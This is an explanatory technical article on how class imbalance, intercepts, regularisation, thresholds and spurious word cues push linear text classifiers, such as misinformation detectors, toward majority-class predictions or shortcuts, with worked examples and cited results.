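# Class imbalance and shortcut learning in linear text classifiers

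## Text classifiers, rare classes and shortcuts

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam", or "true claim" or "false claim". Programmers usually train a classifier on texts that people have already labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. The training algorithm uses these examples to determine which features of a text go with which label. The simplest kind of classifier in wide use is the linear classifier. It has a numerical weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words in a text, adds a constant called the intercept, and compares the total with a threshold.

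Linear classifiers have two well-known weaknesses. They tend to give the common label to almost everything when the other label is rare in the training data, and they tend to rely on features that one class has only because of how the data was collected. Both weaknesses matter for detecting misinformation, because false posts are usually a minority and the wording of a claim often does not show whether it is true.

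### From words to a score

A training algorithm works on numbers, so the first step turns each text into a list of them. Linear classifiers commonly use TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency. Term frequency (tf) is the number of times a word occurs in the text. Inverse document frequency (idf) is a factor that grows as the word gets rarer across the whole collection, since a word that occurs in every text does little to tell the texts apart. With n texts, of which df(t) contain the word t, the default formula in scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a chapter in the manual of a popular Python library, is

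$$\text{idf}(t) = \ln\frac{1+n}{1+\text{df}(t)} + 1$$

The program multiplies tf by idf for every word. It then divides each product by the square root of the sum of the squared products, so that long texts do not get bigger numbers than short ones.

In a collection of two posts, "vaccines cause illness" and "vaccines prevent illness", the words "vaccines" and "illness" occur in both, so their idf is ln(3/3) + 1 = 1. "Cause" and "prevent" occur in one post each, so their idf is ln(3/2) + 1 ≈ 1.405. With the words in the order vaccines, illness, cause, prevent, the first post's vector is (1, 1, 1.405, 0) before normalization. Dividing it by its length, about 1.994, gives (0.50, 0.50, 0.70, 0). The second post's normalized vector is (0.50, 0.50, 0, 0.70).

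Real vectors are much longer and almost all zeros. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026), news articles converted into TF-IDF vectors with 50,000 features had about 190 nonzero entries on average. The conversion also discards word order, so "reporters misled officials" and "officials misled reporters" get identical vectors, although counting pairs of neighbouring words as extra features recovers some of the order. According to scikit-learn's manual, the conversion also ignores any word that never occurred in the training texts, because the word list has no slot for it.

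A linear classifier turns the vector x into a score z with a weight for each entry and an intercept b:

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Vx_V + b$$

Logistic regression, one of the two standard linear classifiers, treats this score, z, as the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Jurafsky and Martin (2025) therefore call z the logit in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts z into the probability p. Suppose a classifier trained to detect false posts has weights of 0.4 for "vaccines", 0.4 for "illness", 2 for "cause" and −2 for "prevent", with an intercept of −1. "Vaccines cause illness" then scores about 0.8, which means a 69% probability of being false. "Vaccines prevent illness" scores about −2, or 12%. A post containing only unknown words scores −1 from the intercept alone, or 27%, so it is labelled "true" without any evidence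 from its words.

Training looks for weights that make the loss small, the loss being a number for how badly a score fits the label. Write the label y as +1 for a false post and −1 for a true one, so that yz is positive whenever the classifier is right. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The linear support vector machine, the other standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss:

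$$\text{logistic: } \ln(1+e^{-yz}) \qquad\qquad \text{hinge: } \max(0,\ 1-yz)$$

If "vaccines cause illness" is labelled "false" and scores 0.8, its logistic loss is 0.37 and its hinge loss is 0.2. With the opposite label, the losses would be 1.17 and 1.8. "Vaccines prevent illness", labelled "true", is classified correctly by a wide margin with a score of −2. Its logistic loss is still 0.13, but its hinge loss is zero. Every training text therefore affects the weights of a logistic regression, whereas correctly classified texts far from the boundary do not affect those of a support vector machine.

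Fan, Chang and colleagues (2008), in *LIBLINEAR*, a software library for linear classification, put both models into one formula:

$$\min_{w}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \text{loss}_i$$

The first term keeps the weights small (regularisation), and the constant C sets how much fitting the training texts matters relative to keeping the weights small. LIBLINEAR omits the intercept by default, on the grounds that it makes little difference when there are very many features. Users can add one, and the standard version of the formula then shrinks it along with the word weights.

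In one demonstration, Fan and colleagues used the library to train a support vector machine on a newsgroup collection in under a second, and the trained classifier labeled 96.6% of the test texts correctly. The collection has 19,996 texts and 1,355,191 features. Having about 68 times as many features as texts is not unusual for language data.

### What a pre-trained encoder does differently

In the vectors above, "cause" is the same feature in "vaccines cause illness" and in "vaccines do not cause illness". A pre-trained encoder is a neural network that uses the surrounding words to compute each word's vector, so the two occurrences get different vectors. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built the best-known early example, *BERT*. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the word pieces at random and masked most of those. They then trained the network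 to predict the original pieces from the text on both sides, which needs no human labels. To make a classifier, they added one output layer and trained the whole network on the task's labelled examples. The network has 110 million or 340 million parameters, depending on the version.

Training everything in this way is called full fine-tuning. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also describes a method that takes less compute, in which the encoder stays frozen and only the classifier on top of it is trained. If that classifier is a single linear layer, researchers call it a linear probe. A linear probe is still a linear classifier, with the same losses and the same intercept term, and only its features differ. It might receive around a thousand numbers, none of which stands for a particular word, instead of 50,000 mostly zero values, one per word.

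The accuracy gap between a probe on a frozen encoder and full fine-tuning depends on the number of labelled examples and on how much of the encoder the probe uses. Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, compared the two methods on RoBERTa-large, a later relative of BERT, and averaged the results over 11 English datasets. With 512 labelled training examples, a probe on the last layer reached 87.2% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 93.2%. With up to 8,192 examples, they reached 91.3% and 94.7%. But a linear probe that used twelve layers, and sixteen different fill-in-the-blank sentences wrapped around the text, reached 92.5% with 512 examples, so the frozen encoder already contained most of the information required for these tasks. The gap was wider on six further datasets that Uddin and colleagues held back, most of them with more than two classes, where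 the richer probe stayed almost three points behind fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning can be less accurate than training only the output layer when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten image datasets. On test images from the same source as the training images, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy and training only the output layer averaged 83%. On images from a different source, the averages were 59% and 66%. They argue that fine-tuning changes the features that are active in the training images and leaves the rest nearly as they were, while the output layer adapts to the changed features. The sizes of these gaps may not hold for text, but the results are a reason to doubt that the model with the better test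 score is always the safer one.

### Rare labels, artefacts and shortcuts

Suppose a team collects 1,000 posts about health, 50 of which fact-checkers have found to be false. "False" is the minority class, "true" is the majority class, and the uneven split is called class imbalance. The class prior of a label is its share of the examples, here 5% for "false". The prior can differ between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later used on. For example, Verma's corpus of fake and real news is 46% fake overall, but a test set that Verma drew from separate topics is 12% fake.

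An artefact is a feature of a dataset that comes from how people collected or labelled it rather than from the task. In the same corpus, the name of the news agency Reuters appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, because the real articles all came from one newswire. Artefacts are a common source of spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and the label that hold in the training data but not where the classifier is used. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of film reviews in which "Spielberg" happens to appear mostly in positive ones. If the health team gathered its false posts during a measles outbreak, the word "measles" will be correlated with the label "false" in the training set, but that link may be gone from posts written a year later.

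A classifier that flags every post containing "measles" has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. They reach this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Many rules do not fit the training data. Others fit it but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. The remaining rules include both the intended one and shortcuts, and only data that differ systematically from the training set can distinguish them.

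Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes moved. Position predicted the label as well as shape did in the training pictures, so the network could not have learned from them that shape was the intended feature. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia from X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate, in effect learning a separate class prior for each hospital.

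An ordinary test set cannot reveal a shortcut, because it is drawn at random from the same collection as the training set and contains the same accidental correlations. Zhou and colleagues therefore planted a shortcut of their own. They removed the word "honestly" from restaurant and business reviews, then put it back with a probability that rose from zero for one-star reviews to one for five-star reviews. A fine-tuned BERT predicted the star rating correctly for 63% of the test reviews that followed this pattern and for 36% when the pattern was reversed. On a dataset of emotions, accuracy fell from 91% to 20%. The cue was artificially strong, but the experiment shows that pre-training alone does not protect a classifier from a single misleading word.

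Uninformative labels are labels that the text does not predict. They may be random, heavily corrupted, or dependent on facts outside the text. For example, the sentence "The health minister resigned this morning" reads the same on the day it is true as on the day before, when it is false. A classifier that sees only the sentence cannot tell these cases apart, however large its training set, so anything it learns from such labels must reflect something other than the claim's truth.

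### Measuring a classifier when one class is rare

In the earlier example of 1,000 health posts, "false" is the positive class, the one the classifier is supposed to find. A true positive (TP) is a false post that the classifier flags, and a false negative (FN) is a false post that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a true post that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a true post that it doesn't flag.

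A rule that labels every post true is right for 950 posts out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 95%, but it finds no misinformation. Jurafsky and Martin give the similar example of a pie company that searches a million tweets for the 100 that mention its pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate. By comparison, a second, hypothetical misinformation classifier flags 60 posts and is correct on 30 of them.

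| Measure | How to compute it | Everything is true | Flags 60, 30 rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all posts | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0/0, by convention 0 | 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0 | 0.60 |
| F1 for "false" | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0 | 0.55 |
| F1 for "true" | the same, with "true" as the positive class | 0.97 | 0.97 |
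| Macro-F1 | mean of the two F1 values | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the recall on each class | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Accuracy does not distinguish the two, but recall does, as does any measure that scores the 50 false posts separately. Here, a rule that ignores the text of the posts gets a macro-F1 of 0.49, which someone who does not know the class prior might mistake for the score of a mediocre classifier that does use the text.

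All of these measures depend on the threshold. Two others depend only on how the scores rank the posts. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen false post scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Its chance level is 0.5 whatever the class prior. Verma used this as a check by randomly shuffling the labels of the news corpus and retraining, and got 0.4974, as expected for labels that carry no information. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each false post, going down the ranking from the top. Its chance level is the share of positives, which is 0.05 for the health posts. The everything-is-true rule gives all posts the same score, so it is at chance level on both measures.

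The difference between ROC-AUC and average precision grows as positives get rarer. If a classifier ranks 50 true posts first, then all 50 false posts, then the other 900 true posts, a moderator who reads only the top 50 will find no misinformation. The ROC-AUC is still 0.95, because each false post outranks 900 of the 950 true posts, but the average precision is 0.31.

### Two different faults

In majority-class prediction, a classifier labels every post true, or comes close to doing so. In reliance on artefacts, it uses cues such as the word "measles" or the name of a news agency. Either fault can occur without the other. A classifier may rank false posts sensibly, based on what they claim, and still label them all true because none of their scores reaches the threshold. Another, trained on equal numbers of false and true articles, may have excellent recall and a macro-F1 close to 1 while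 recognising only a newswire's house style. Majority-class prediction shows up as low recall for false posts on an ordinary test set, but detecting reliance on artefacts requires data where the artefact is missing or appears with the opposite class.

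## How the intercept and the threshold produce majority-class predictions

A classifier can label every post true even when training has found the best possible weights. The simplest case is one where the words carry no information. Take the 1,000 health posts, 50 of them false, and suppose that each word is equally common in the false posts and the true ones. If all weights are zero, every post gets the same score b, and the total logistic loss is

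$$50\ln(1+e^{-b}) + 950\ln(1+e^{b})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1,000p = 50, where p is the probability that corresponds to b. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier gives every post a probability of 5%, the class prior, and the intercept is the log-odds of that prior:

$$b = \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = \ln\frac{50}{950} \approx -2.94$$

Zero weights are the best choice here. At this intercept, each false post that contains a given word pulls the word's weight up by 0.95, the gap between the post's label and its predicted probability. Each true post that contains the word pulls the weight down by 0.05. If the word occurs in 10% of both classes, which is 5 false posts and 95 true posts, the upward pull (5 × 0.95) and the downward pull (95 × 0.05) are both 4.75, so the weight stays at zero. In a real sample the two shares are almost never exactly equal, so the fitted weights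 differ from zero by chance, which is a form of overfitting.

The usual threshold for flagging a post is a score of zero, or a probability of 50%. With an intercept of −2.94, the words in a post have to add more than 2.94 to the score for the post to be flagged. Since e^2.94 is about 19, they have to multiply the odds of "false" by more than about 19.

A linear support vector machine makes the same predictions with a different intercept. With zero weights, its total hinge loss is 50 × max(0, 1 − b) + 950 × max(0, 1 + b), which is lowest at b = −1. The minimum would also be at −1 if 400 of the 1,000 posts were false, so the intercept shows which class is larger but not by how much.

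### When the words do help

Informative words add to the same starting point. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, write the true log-odds as a sum of two parts, which for the health posts are

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{words})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{words})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{words}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{words}\mid\text{true})}$$

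The first part depends only on the class prior and the second only on the words. Suppose "miracle" occurs in 20 of the 50 false posts (40%) and 38 of the 950 true ones (4%). The word is 10 times as common in false posts, which is strong evidence for a single word, but there are 19 times as many true posts. A post containing "miracle" therefore has a 20/58, or 34%, chance of being false, so the classifier labels it true.

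Leaving these 58 posts unflagged is the right decision for accuracy, because flagging them all would catch 20 false posts but wrongly flag 38 true ones, raising the number of errors from 50 to 68. More generally, the rule with the fewest expected errors gives each post its more probable label, so it flags nothing if no post has more than a 50% chance of being false. Glasserman and Li also analyse a loss that counts errors on each side of a fixed threshold, with a penalty for each kind. Once the majority class is large enough, the weights that minimise this loss are exactly zero.

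The classifier still ranks the posts usefully. It puts the 58 posts with "miracle" at the top, and a moderator who reads them will find 20 false posts, compared with about three in a random sample of the same size. The ROC-AUC is 0.68. Adding a constant to every score does not change their order, so the intercept has no effect on ROC-AUC or average precision.

*The impact of class imbalance in logistic regression models for low-default portfolios* (Schutte, Pretorius and colleagues, 2026) tests this separation on simulated bank loans. It varies the share of loans that default (1%, 5% or 10%) while keeping the predictors equally informative, and repeats each simulation 500 times. With enough data, the Gini coefficient, a ranking measure equal to 2 × ROC-AUC − 1, converged to the same value at all three default rates, but F1 did not. At one moderate level of predictor strength, the best F1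 a bank could expect was about 0.48 with 10% defaults, 0.36 with 5% and 0.13 with 1%.

A threshold fixed at 50% cannot explain that drop, because Schutte and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on separate validation data. The best threshold fell as defaults became rarer, but even at that threshold, the same ranking yields lower precision when there are more negatives per positive. Their simulations used between one and six predictors, so they provide little evidence about how well a classifier can estimate thousands of word weights from 50 posts.

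Older studies of support vector machines on text support the same conclusion. Brank, Milić-Frayling and colleagues (2003) trained linear support vector machines on collections with very few positive examples. The weights gave the boundary a reasonable orientation, but the threshold was too conservative. Sun, Lim and Liu (2009) compared ten common methods for imbalanced text on three standard collections, using the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends only on how the documents are ranked. The plain support vector machine, with none of the proposed remedies, often learned the best decision surface. They concluded that researchers should pay more attention to thresholds.

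### Strong regularisation

If regularisation does not penalise the intercept, a strong enough penalty makes the classifier predict roughly the class prior for every text, even when the words are informative. The table shows a logistic regression fitted to the 1,000 posts with a single feature, which is 1 if the post contains "miracle" and 0 if not. C is the constant in LIBLINEAR's formula, and a smaller C means a stronger penalty.

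| C | Weight of "miracle" | Intercept | Probability of "false" with "miracle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.77 | −3.41 | 34% |
| 1 | 2.49 | −3.33 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | −3.06 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.17 | −2.96 | 6% |

The same penalty has a stronger effect on TF-IDF features because their values are small. An article vector in Verma's news corpus has length 1 and about 190 nonzero entries, so a typical entry is around 0.07. A word with that entry would need a weight of about 40 to add 2.94 to the score. With C = 1, a weight of 40 adds 800 to the quantity that training minimises. A classifier that ignores the words has a total loss of only about 199 on the 1,000 health posts, so training would never produce such a weight. In long texts, a flag therefore requires many words that all raise the score. The problem is milder in short posts, which have fewer and larger entries.

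When LIBLINEAR shrinks the intercept along with the weights, a word that is evidence of a false post can get a weight that favors "true". For the health posts, when C is very small, the best intercept is about −450C and the best weight for "miracle" is about −9C. The weight is negative because more true posts than false posts contain the word, 38 against 20, and the shrunken intercept no longer accounts for true posts being more common overall. All the scores are close to zero but still on the "true" side of it.

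A penalty that works well on balanced data can become too strong as the majority grows. In *Issues using Logistic Regression for Highly Imbalanced data*, Li, Adams and Bellotti (2017) simulated a penalised logistic regression, keeping the minority class fixed while adding majority examples. The weights approached zero, and the predicted probabilities approached the class shares regardless of an example's features. This happened with both common penalties, ridge (on squared weights) and lasso (on absolute weights).

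Whether the weights go to zero depends on how the software scales the penalty. If it averages the loss over all the training texts, 50 false posts contribute less and less to that average as true posts accumulate, while the penalty stays the same size, so the weights go to zero. If it sums the losses, as LIBLINEAR does, the influence of the 50 posts does not shrink in this way, and the weights settle at a reduced but nonzero value.

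### When the majority grows without bound

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression without a penalty, where the set of minority examples is fixed and the number of majority examples, N, goes to infinity. The intercept falls without limit, roughly like a constant minus ln N, while the weights usually converge to finite values.

The limit follows from the conditions that hold where the logistic loss is lowest. At that point the upward and downward pulls on each weight are equal, and so are the pulls on the intercept. As N grows, all predicted probabilities shrink towards zero, which simplifies both sides. Each minority example then pulls with a force close to 1, and each majority example with a force close to its predicted probability, about e^b · e^(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of its features. So

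$$n\bar{x} \approx e^{b}\sum_{\text{majority}} x\,e^{w\cdot x} \qquad\text{and}\qquad n \approx e^{b}\sum_{\text{majority}} e^{w\cdot x}$$

where x̄ is the average feature vector of the minority class. Dividing one equation by the other removes both n and the intercept. With F₀ for the distribution of majority examples, the result is Owen's equation for the limiting weights:

$$\frac{\int x\,e^{w\cdot x}\,dF_0(x)}{\int e^{w\cdot x}\,dF_0(x)} = \bar{x}$$

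Statisticians call the reweighting on the left "exponential tilting". It counts each majority example e^(w·x) times, and the correct w makes the majority's reweighted average equal the minority's average. Tilting has to raise the share of true posts containing "miracle" from 4% to 40%. This requires e^w = 16, or w = 2.77, the same weight as in the unpenalised fit to 1,000 posts.

That agreement is exact for a single word. *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (Runge, 2017) proves that in simple cases like this, copying the majority examples any number of times changes only the intercept. If the health team had 9,500 true posts instead of 950, with the same word shares, the weight of "miracle" would still be 2.77. The intercept would drop from −3.41 to −5.72, and the probability for a post with the word from 34% to 5%. With several present-or-absent features, the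 agreement is only approximate, but the difference was negligible in Runge's simulations.

In Owen's limit of extreme imbalance, a linear classifier's weights depend on the minority examples only through their mean, so a single example placed at that mean would give the same weights. Owen tested this on a six-feature dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, 608 of them active against a biological target. When he replaced the 608 active compounds with a single one that had their average features and refitted the model, the new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the original ones. The predicted probabilities all go to zero in the limit, but their ratios do not, so a fraud investigator can still use the scores to decide which cases to check first.

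The mean of the minority class is a poor summary when the class consists of several distinct groups. Li and colleagues built an example with 10,000 majority points centred on zero and 100 minority points in two tight clusters on opposite sides of zero, so the two classes had almost the same mean. Logistic regression gave both features weights close to zero (0.011 and 0.004) and an intercept of −4.605, which is ln(100/10,000). Its ROC-AUC was 0.503, about chance level. When Li and colleagues treated the two clusters as separate classes, the ROC-AUC rose to 0.684.

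Similarly, if half of the false posts used a word more often than true posts do and the other half used it less often, their average rate could match the true posts' average, and the word would get almost no weight. Li, Bellotti and Adams (2019) later extended the result about the mean to weighted and penalised logistic regression in *Issues using logistic regression with class imbalance*. They also found, on simulated data and real mortgages, that models that capture the structure of the rare class often predict better.

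Glasserman and Li extended Owen's theorem to a broad family of loss functions. For every loss in the family, the intercept diverges and the weights converge as the majority class grows. Many of these losses give the same limiting weights as logistic regression, but the exponential loss used in AdaBoost gives different weights, which depend on the whole minority distribution. The family does not include the hinge loss, so the theorem does not cover support vector machines.

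Of all the distributions that a minority class with the given mean could have, one is hardest to tell apart from the majority. According to Glasserman and Li, the shared limiting weights are the best ones for that distribution. They argue that this makes logistic regression cautious about assigning examples to the minority class, and that it should do best at thresholds that produce few false alarms. A moderation team that wants to catch nearly all false posts would instead need a classifier that does well at thresholds where false alarms are more common.

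The limit can be a poor approximation in a dataset of ordinary size. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out how much the fitted weights vary around it. For one normally distributed feature, the variance is proportional to e^(d²)(1 + d²), where d is the distance between the two class means in standard deviations of the majority. Increasing d from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of majority examples needed for the same precision by about 15,000. The weights of the features that best separate the classes therefore need the most majority examples to estimate precisely.

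### Why sparse text breaks the theorem

Owen's theorem has two conditions. One is that the majority distribution must not have very heavy tails. TF-IDF vectors meet it automatically because none of them is longer than 1. The other is an overlap condition: the majority distribution has to "surround" the minority mean. Formally, there must be some distance ε > 0 and some share δ > 0 such that, in every direction ω from the mean, more than a share δ of the majority lies further than ε away:

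$$\int_{(x-\bar{x})\cdot\omega>\varepsilon} dF_0(x) > \delta \qquad\text{for every unit vector } \omega$$

Tilting cannot move the majority's average in a direction that has no majority examples. Owen illustrates this with a majority spread evenly between 0 and 1 and two minority points at 0.5 and 2, whose mean is 1.25. No reweighting of numbers below 1 can give an average of 1.25, so the weight does not converge. It grew from 2.85 with ten majority points to 9.54 with 100,000.

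Text data often violate this condition. Suppose "hospital" occurs in ten true posts and no false ones. Its mean in the false posts, the minority class, is zero, and no true post can fall below that mean because a word count can't be negative. Making the word's weight more negative always reduces the loss on those ten posts without increasing it on any other, so the best weight is minus infinity. For a word that occurs only in false posts, the weight goes to plus infinity. According to Runge, the weights of present-or-absent features can be finite only if each class has at least one text that contains the word and at least one that doesn't.

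A minority class of 50 posts, each 20 words long, contains at most 1,000 different words. With a vocabulary of 50,000, at least 49,000 words never occur in that class. Regularisation keeps the weights finite in such cases, but their size then depends on the penalty as well as the data. The theorem still helps explain why imbalance affects the intercept and the ranking differently, but it does not predict the weights of a classifier with 50,000 sparse features.

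### The separate bias of naive Bayes

Multinomial naive Bayes is an older linear classifier, and it gets its weights by counting words instead of minimising a loss. For each class it estimates θ, the share of all the words in that class's texts that are a given word. The word's weight for detecting false posts is ln θ(false) − ln θ(true). To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, the usual version adds 1 to every count:

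$$\theta = \frac{\text{occurrences of the word in the class} + 1}{\text{all words in the class} + \text{vocabulary size}}$$

*Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) showed that these weights can favour the class with more training text, even if the classifier treats both classes as equally likely beforehand. The paper illustrates the bias with two coins. Coin 1 lands heads 25% of the time and coin 2 lands heads 20% of the time. The training data contain one toss of coin 1 and two tosses of coin 2, and the classifier attributes a new "heads" to the coin with the higher observed rate of heads. Heads are better evidence for coin 1, but the classifier picks coin 2 27% of the time and coin 1 24% of the time, because two tosses give coin 2 more chances to land heads at least once. The rest of the time the observed rates are tied.

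Their general explanation is that the logarithm is concave, so the average of the logarithms of noisy estimates is lower than the logarithm of their average. The smaller class has less text, so its estimates are noisier and its weights are lowered more.

The added counts can have the same effect. Suppose the false posts contain 1,000 words, the true posts contain 19,000, and the vocabulary has 5,000 words. A word that makes up exactly 1% of the text in both classes should get a weight of zero. But its estimated probability is 11/6,000 for false posts and 191/24,000 for true ones, so it favours "true" by 4.3 to 1. Two such words shift the score by 2.94, as much as the class prior does. The effect reverses for words rarer than one in 5,000, which count as slight evidence for "false", but most words in an ordinary post are more common than that.

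Because this bias is in the weights, it grows with the number of words in a post. Changing the intercept can offset it for posts of one length, but not for all lengths at once. The bias also combines with other errors of naive Bayes. In a collection of Reuters news stories, Rennie and colleagues found that the classifier strongly favored the rare topic "barley". They attributed this to the assumption that words occur independently, which makes the classifier count the same evidence several times when words tend to appear together.

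Complement naive Bayes is meant to correct for class imbalance. It estimates the weights for each class from the texts of all the other classes, so that every estimate uses a similar amount of text. Combined with a rescaling of the weights, it raised accuracy from 58% to 89% on a collection of company web pages sorted by industry, where some classes had much more text than others. On a newsgroup collection with equal classes, the gain was under one percentage point. In a true-or-false classifier, the texts outside one class are just the texts of the other. The difference between the two sets of weights is then the same as in standard naive Bayes, so the method changes nothing without the rescaling.

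### Why F1 can favour flagging everything

Apart from a few effects specific to naive Bayes, everything described so far pushes predictions towards the majority class. Choosing the threshold to maximise F1 instead of accuracy can push them towards the minority class. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier gives every example the same score, labelling them all positive maximises F1, however rare the positives are.

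The proof is short. F1 equals 2TP divided by the sum of the number of actual positives and the number of flagged examples. If the score carries no information, flagging any c of the 1,000 health posts catches 0.05c false ones on average. The expected F1 is

$$\frac{2\times 0.05\,c}{50+c}$$

and this keeps rising as c grows. Flagging 50 posts at random gives an F1 of 0.05, while flagging all 1,000 gives 0.095. Accuracy meanwhile falls to 5%.

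For other measures, different predictions are optimal on the same uninformative scores. In the table, the classifier may break ties at random, and the values are averages over those choices.

| Measure to maximise | Best number of posts to flag | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 0.95 |
| Macro-F1 | 50, at random | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | any number | 0.50 |
| F1 for "false" | 1,000 | 0.095 |

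Two teams can train on the same unpredictable labels and get opposite results, with one classifier flagging nothing and the other flagging everything. The teams may have tuned their thresholds for different performance measures.

When the scores do carry information, tuning for F1 is more useful. Lipton and colleagues showed that if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 30% of the posts given a probability of 30% are false, the best threshold is half of the highest F1 that the classifier can reach. The unpenalised "miracle" classifier gives 58 posts a probability of 34% and the other 942 a probability of 3%. Flagging the 58 yields an F1 of 0.37, so the best threshold is about 0.19. With the standard threshold of 0.5, the same classifier flags nothing and its F1 is zero. An uninformative classifier gives every post a probability of 0.05, which is just above half of its highest F1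 of 0.095, so F1 is highest when every post is flagged.

Since F1 can't exceed 1, the best threshold for calibrated probabilities is never above 0.5. It also depends on the other posts in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 10%, which should be flagged if it has the highest probability in its batch, but not if all the others are at 50%, since the threshold is then about one third. A moderation system tuned this way could treat the same post differently from one week to the next.

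Lipton and colleagues also looked at medical articles, to which a system assigns subject headings from a list of 26,853. Many headings are very rare, and the words that would predict them can get lost, for example when a programmer drops uncommon words to save memory. If the programmer then sets each heading's threshold to maximise its F1, the system assigns these rare headings frequently because no remaining words predict them.

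## Why the minority class suffers more when features are many

Owen's theorem describes a classifier with a fixed set of features and an unlimited number of majority examples. Text classifiers, however, often have more words in their vocabulary than texts in their training set. A linear classifier can then label every training text correctly, even if the labels are random. It still makes mistakes on new texts, and it misclassifies a larger share of the minority class than of the majority.

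### Perfect separation

Training data are linearly separable if some weights and intercept give every false post a positive score and every true post a negative one. Suppose each of the 1,000 health posts contains one word that occurs in no other post, such as a username or a misspelling. A classifier can label all 1,000 posts correctly by giving each of these words a weight of 1 if its post is false and −1 if its post is true, with the intercept and all other weights at zero. The same method would work if the labels were shuffled, so separability is no evidence that the words predict the label.

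A linear classifier can separate the training texts perfectly even if they contain no unique words. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 for each text gives one linear equation per text, with one unknown weight per feature. When features far outnumber texts, these equations almost always have a solution, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out. The main exception in text is when identical texts have opposite labels. If "The health minister resigned this morning" appears once as true and once as false, no weights can separate the two copies.

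Small collections of short texts commonly have more features than texts. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) showed a table of nine Twitter datasets in a talk on their paper, *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. All nine have more distinct words than tweets. The smallest has 359 tweets and 1,562 words, and the largest has 7,535 tweets and 15,851 words.

Data can also be separable with fewer features than texts. If the labels are coin flips and the feature vectors have no special alignment, a large dataset becomes separable at about one feature for every two texts. Fewer features are enough when they predict the label. For normally distributed features, Candès and Sur (2018) proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* that the change is abrupt, with logistic regression almost surely having no finite solution once the ratio of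 features to examples passes a threshold. According to *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020), that threshold depends on the overall strength of the signal but not on how the features correlate.

### From the logistic loss to the widest margin

Once every training post has a score on the correct side of zero, doubling all the weights and the intercept always lowers the logistic loss, so no finite solution exists. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow without limit. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weight vector, meaning the relative sizes of the weights.

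Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, which lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. With labels y of +1 or −1 as before, it solves

$$\text{maximise } \kappa \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ \kappa \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \lVert w\rVert\le 1$$

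A post's pull on the weights is one minus the predicted probability of its correct label, and for a well-classified post it shrinks exponentially as the score grows. Two false posts with scores of 1 and 2 have pulls of 0.27 and 0.12, so both matter. Once the weights are ten times as large, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first post pulls about 22,000 times as hard as the second. From then on, almost every update comes from the posts closest to the boundary, called support vectors, and the weight vector turns into a weighted sum of them, which is exactly the form of the max-margin solution.

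Gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction very slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the distance to the max-margin direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies specifically to plain gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam can converge to a different direction. The theorem also covers only models without a separate intercept. Adding one as a constant feature means that the limiting solution keeps the intercept small along with the weights.

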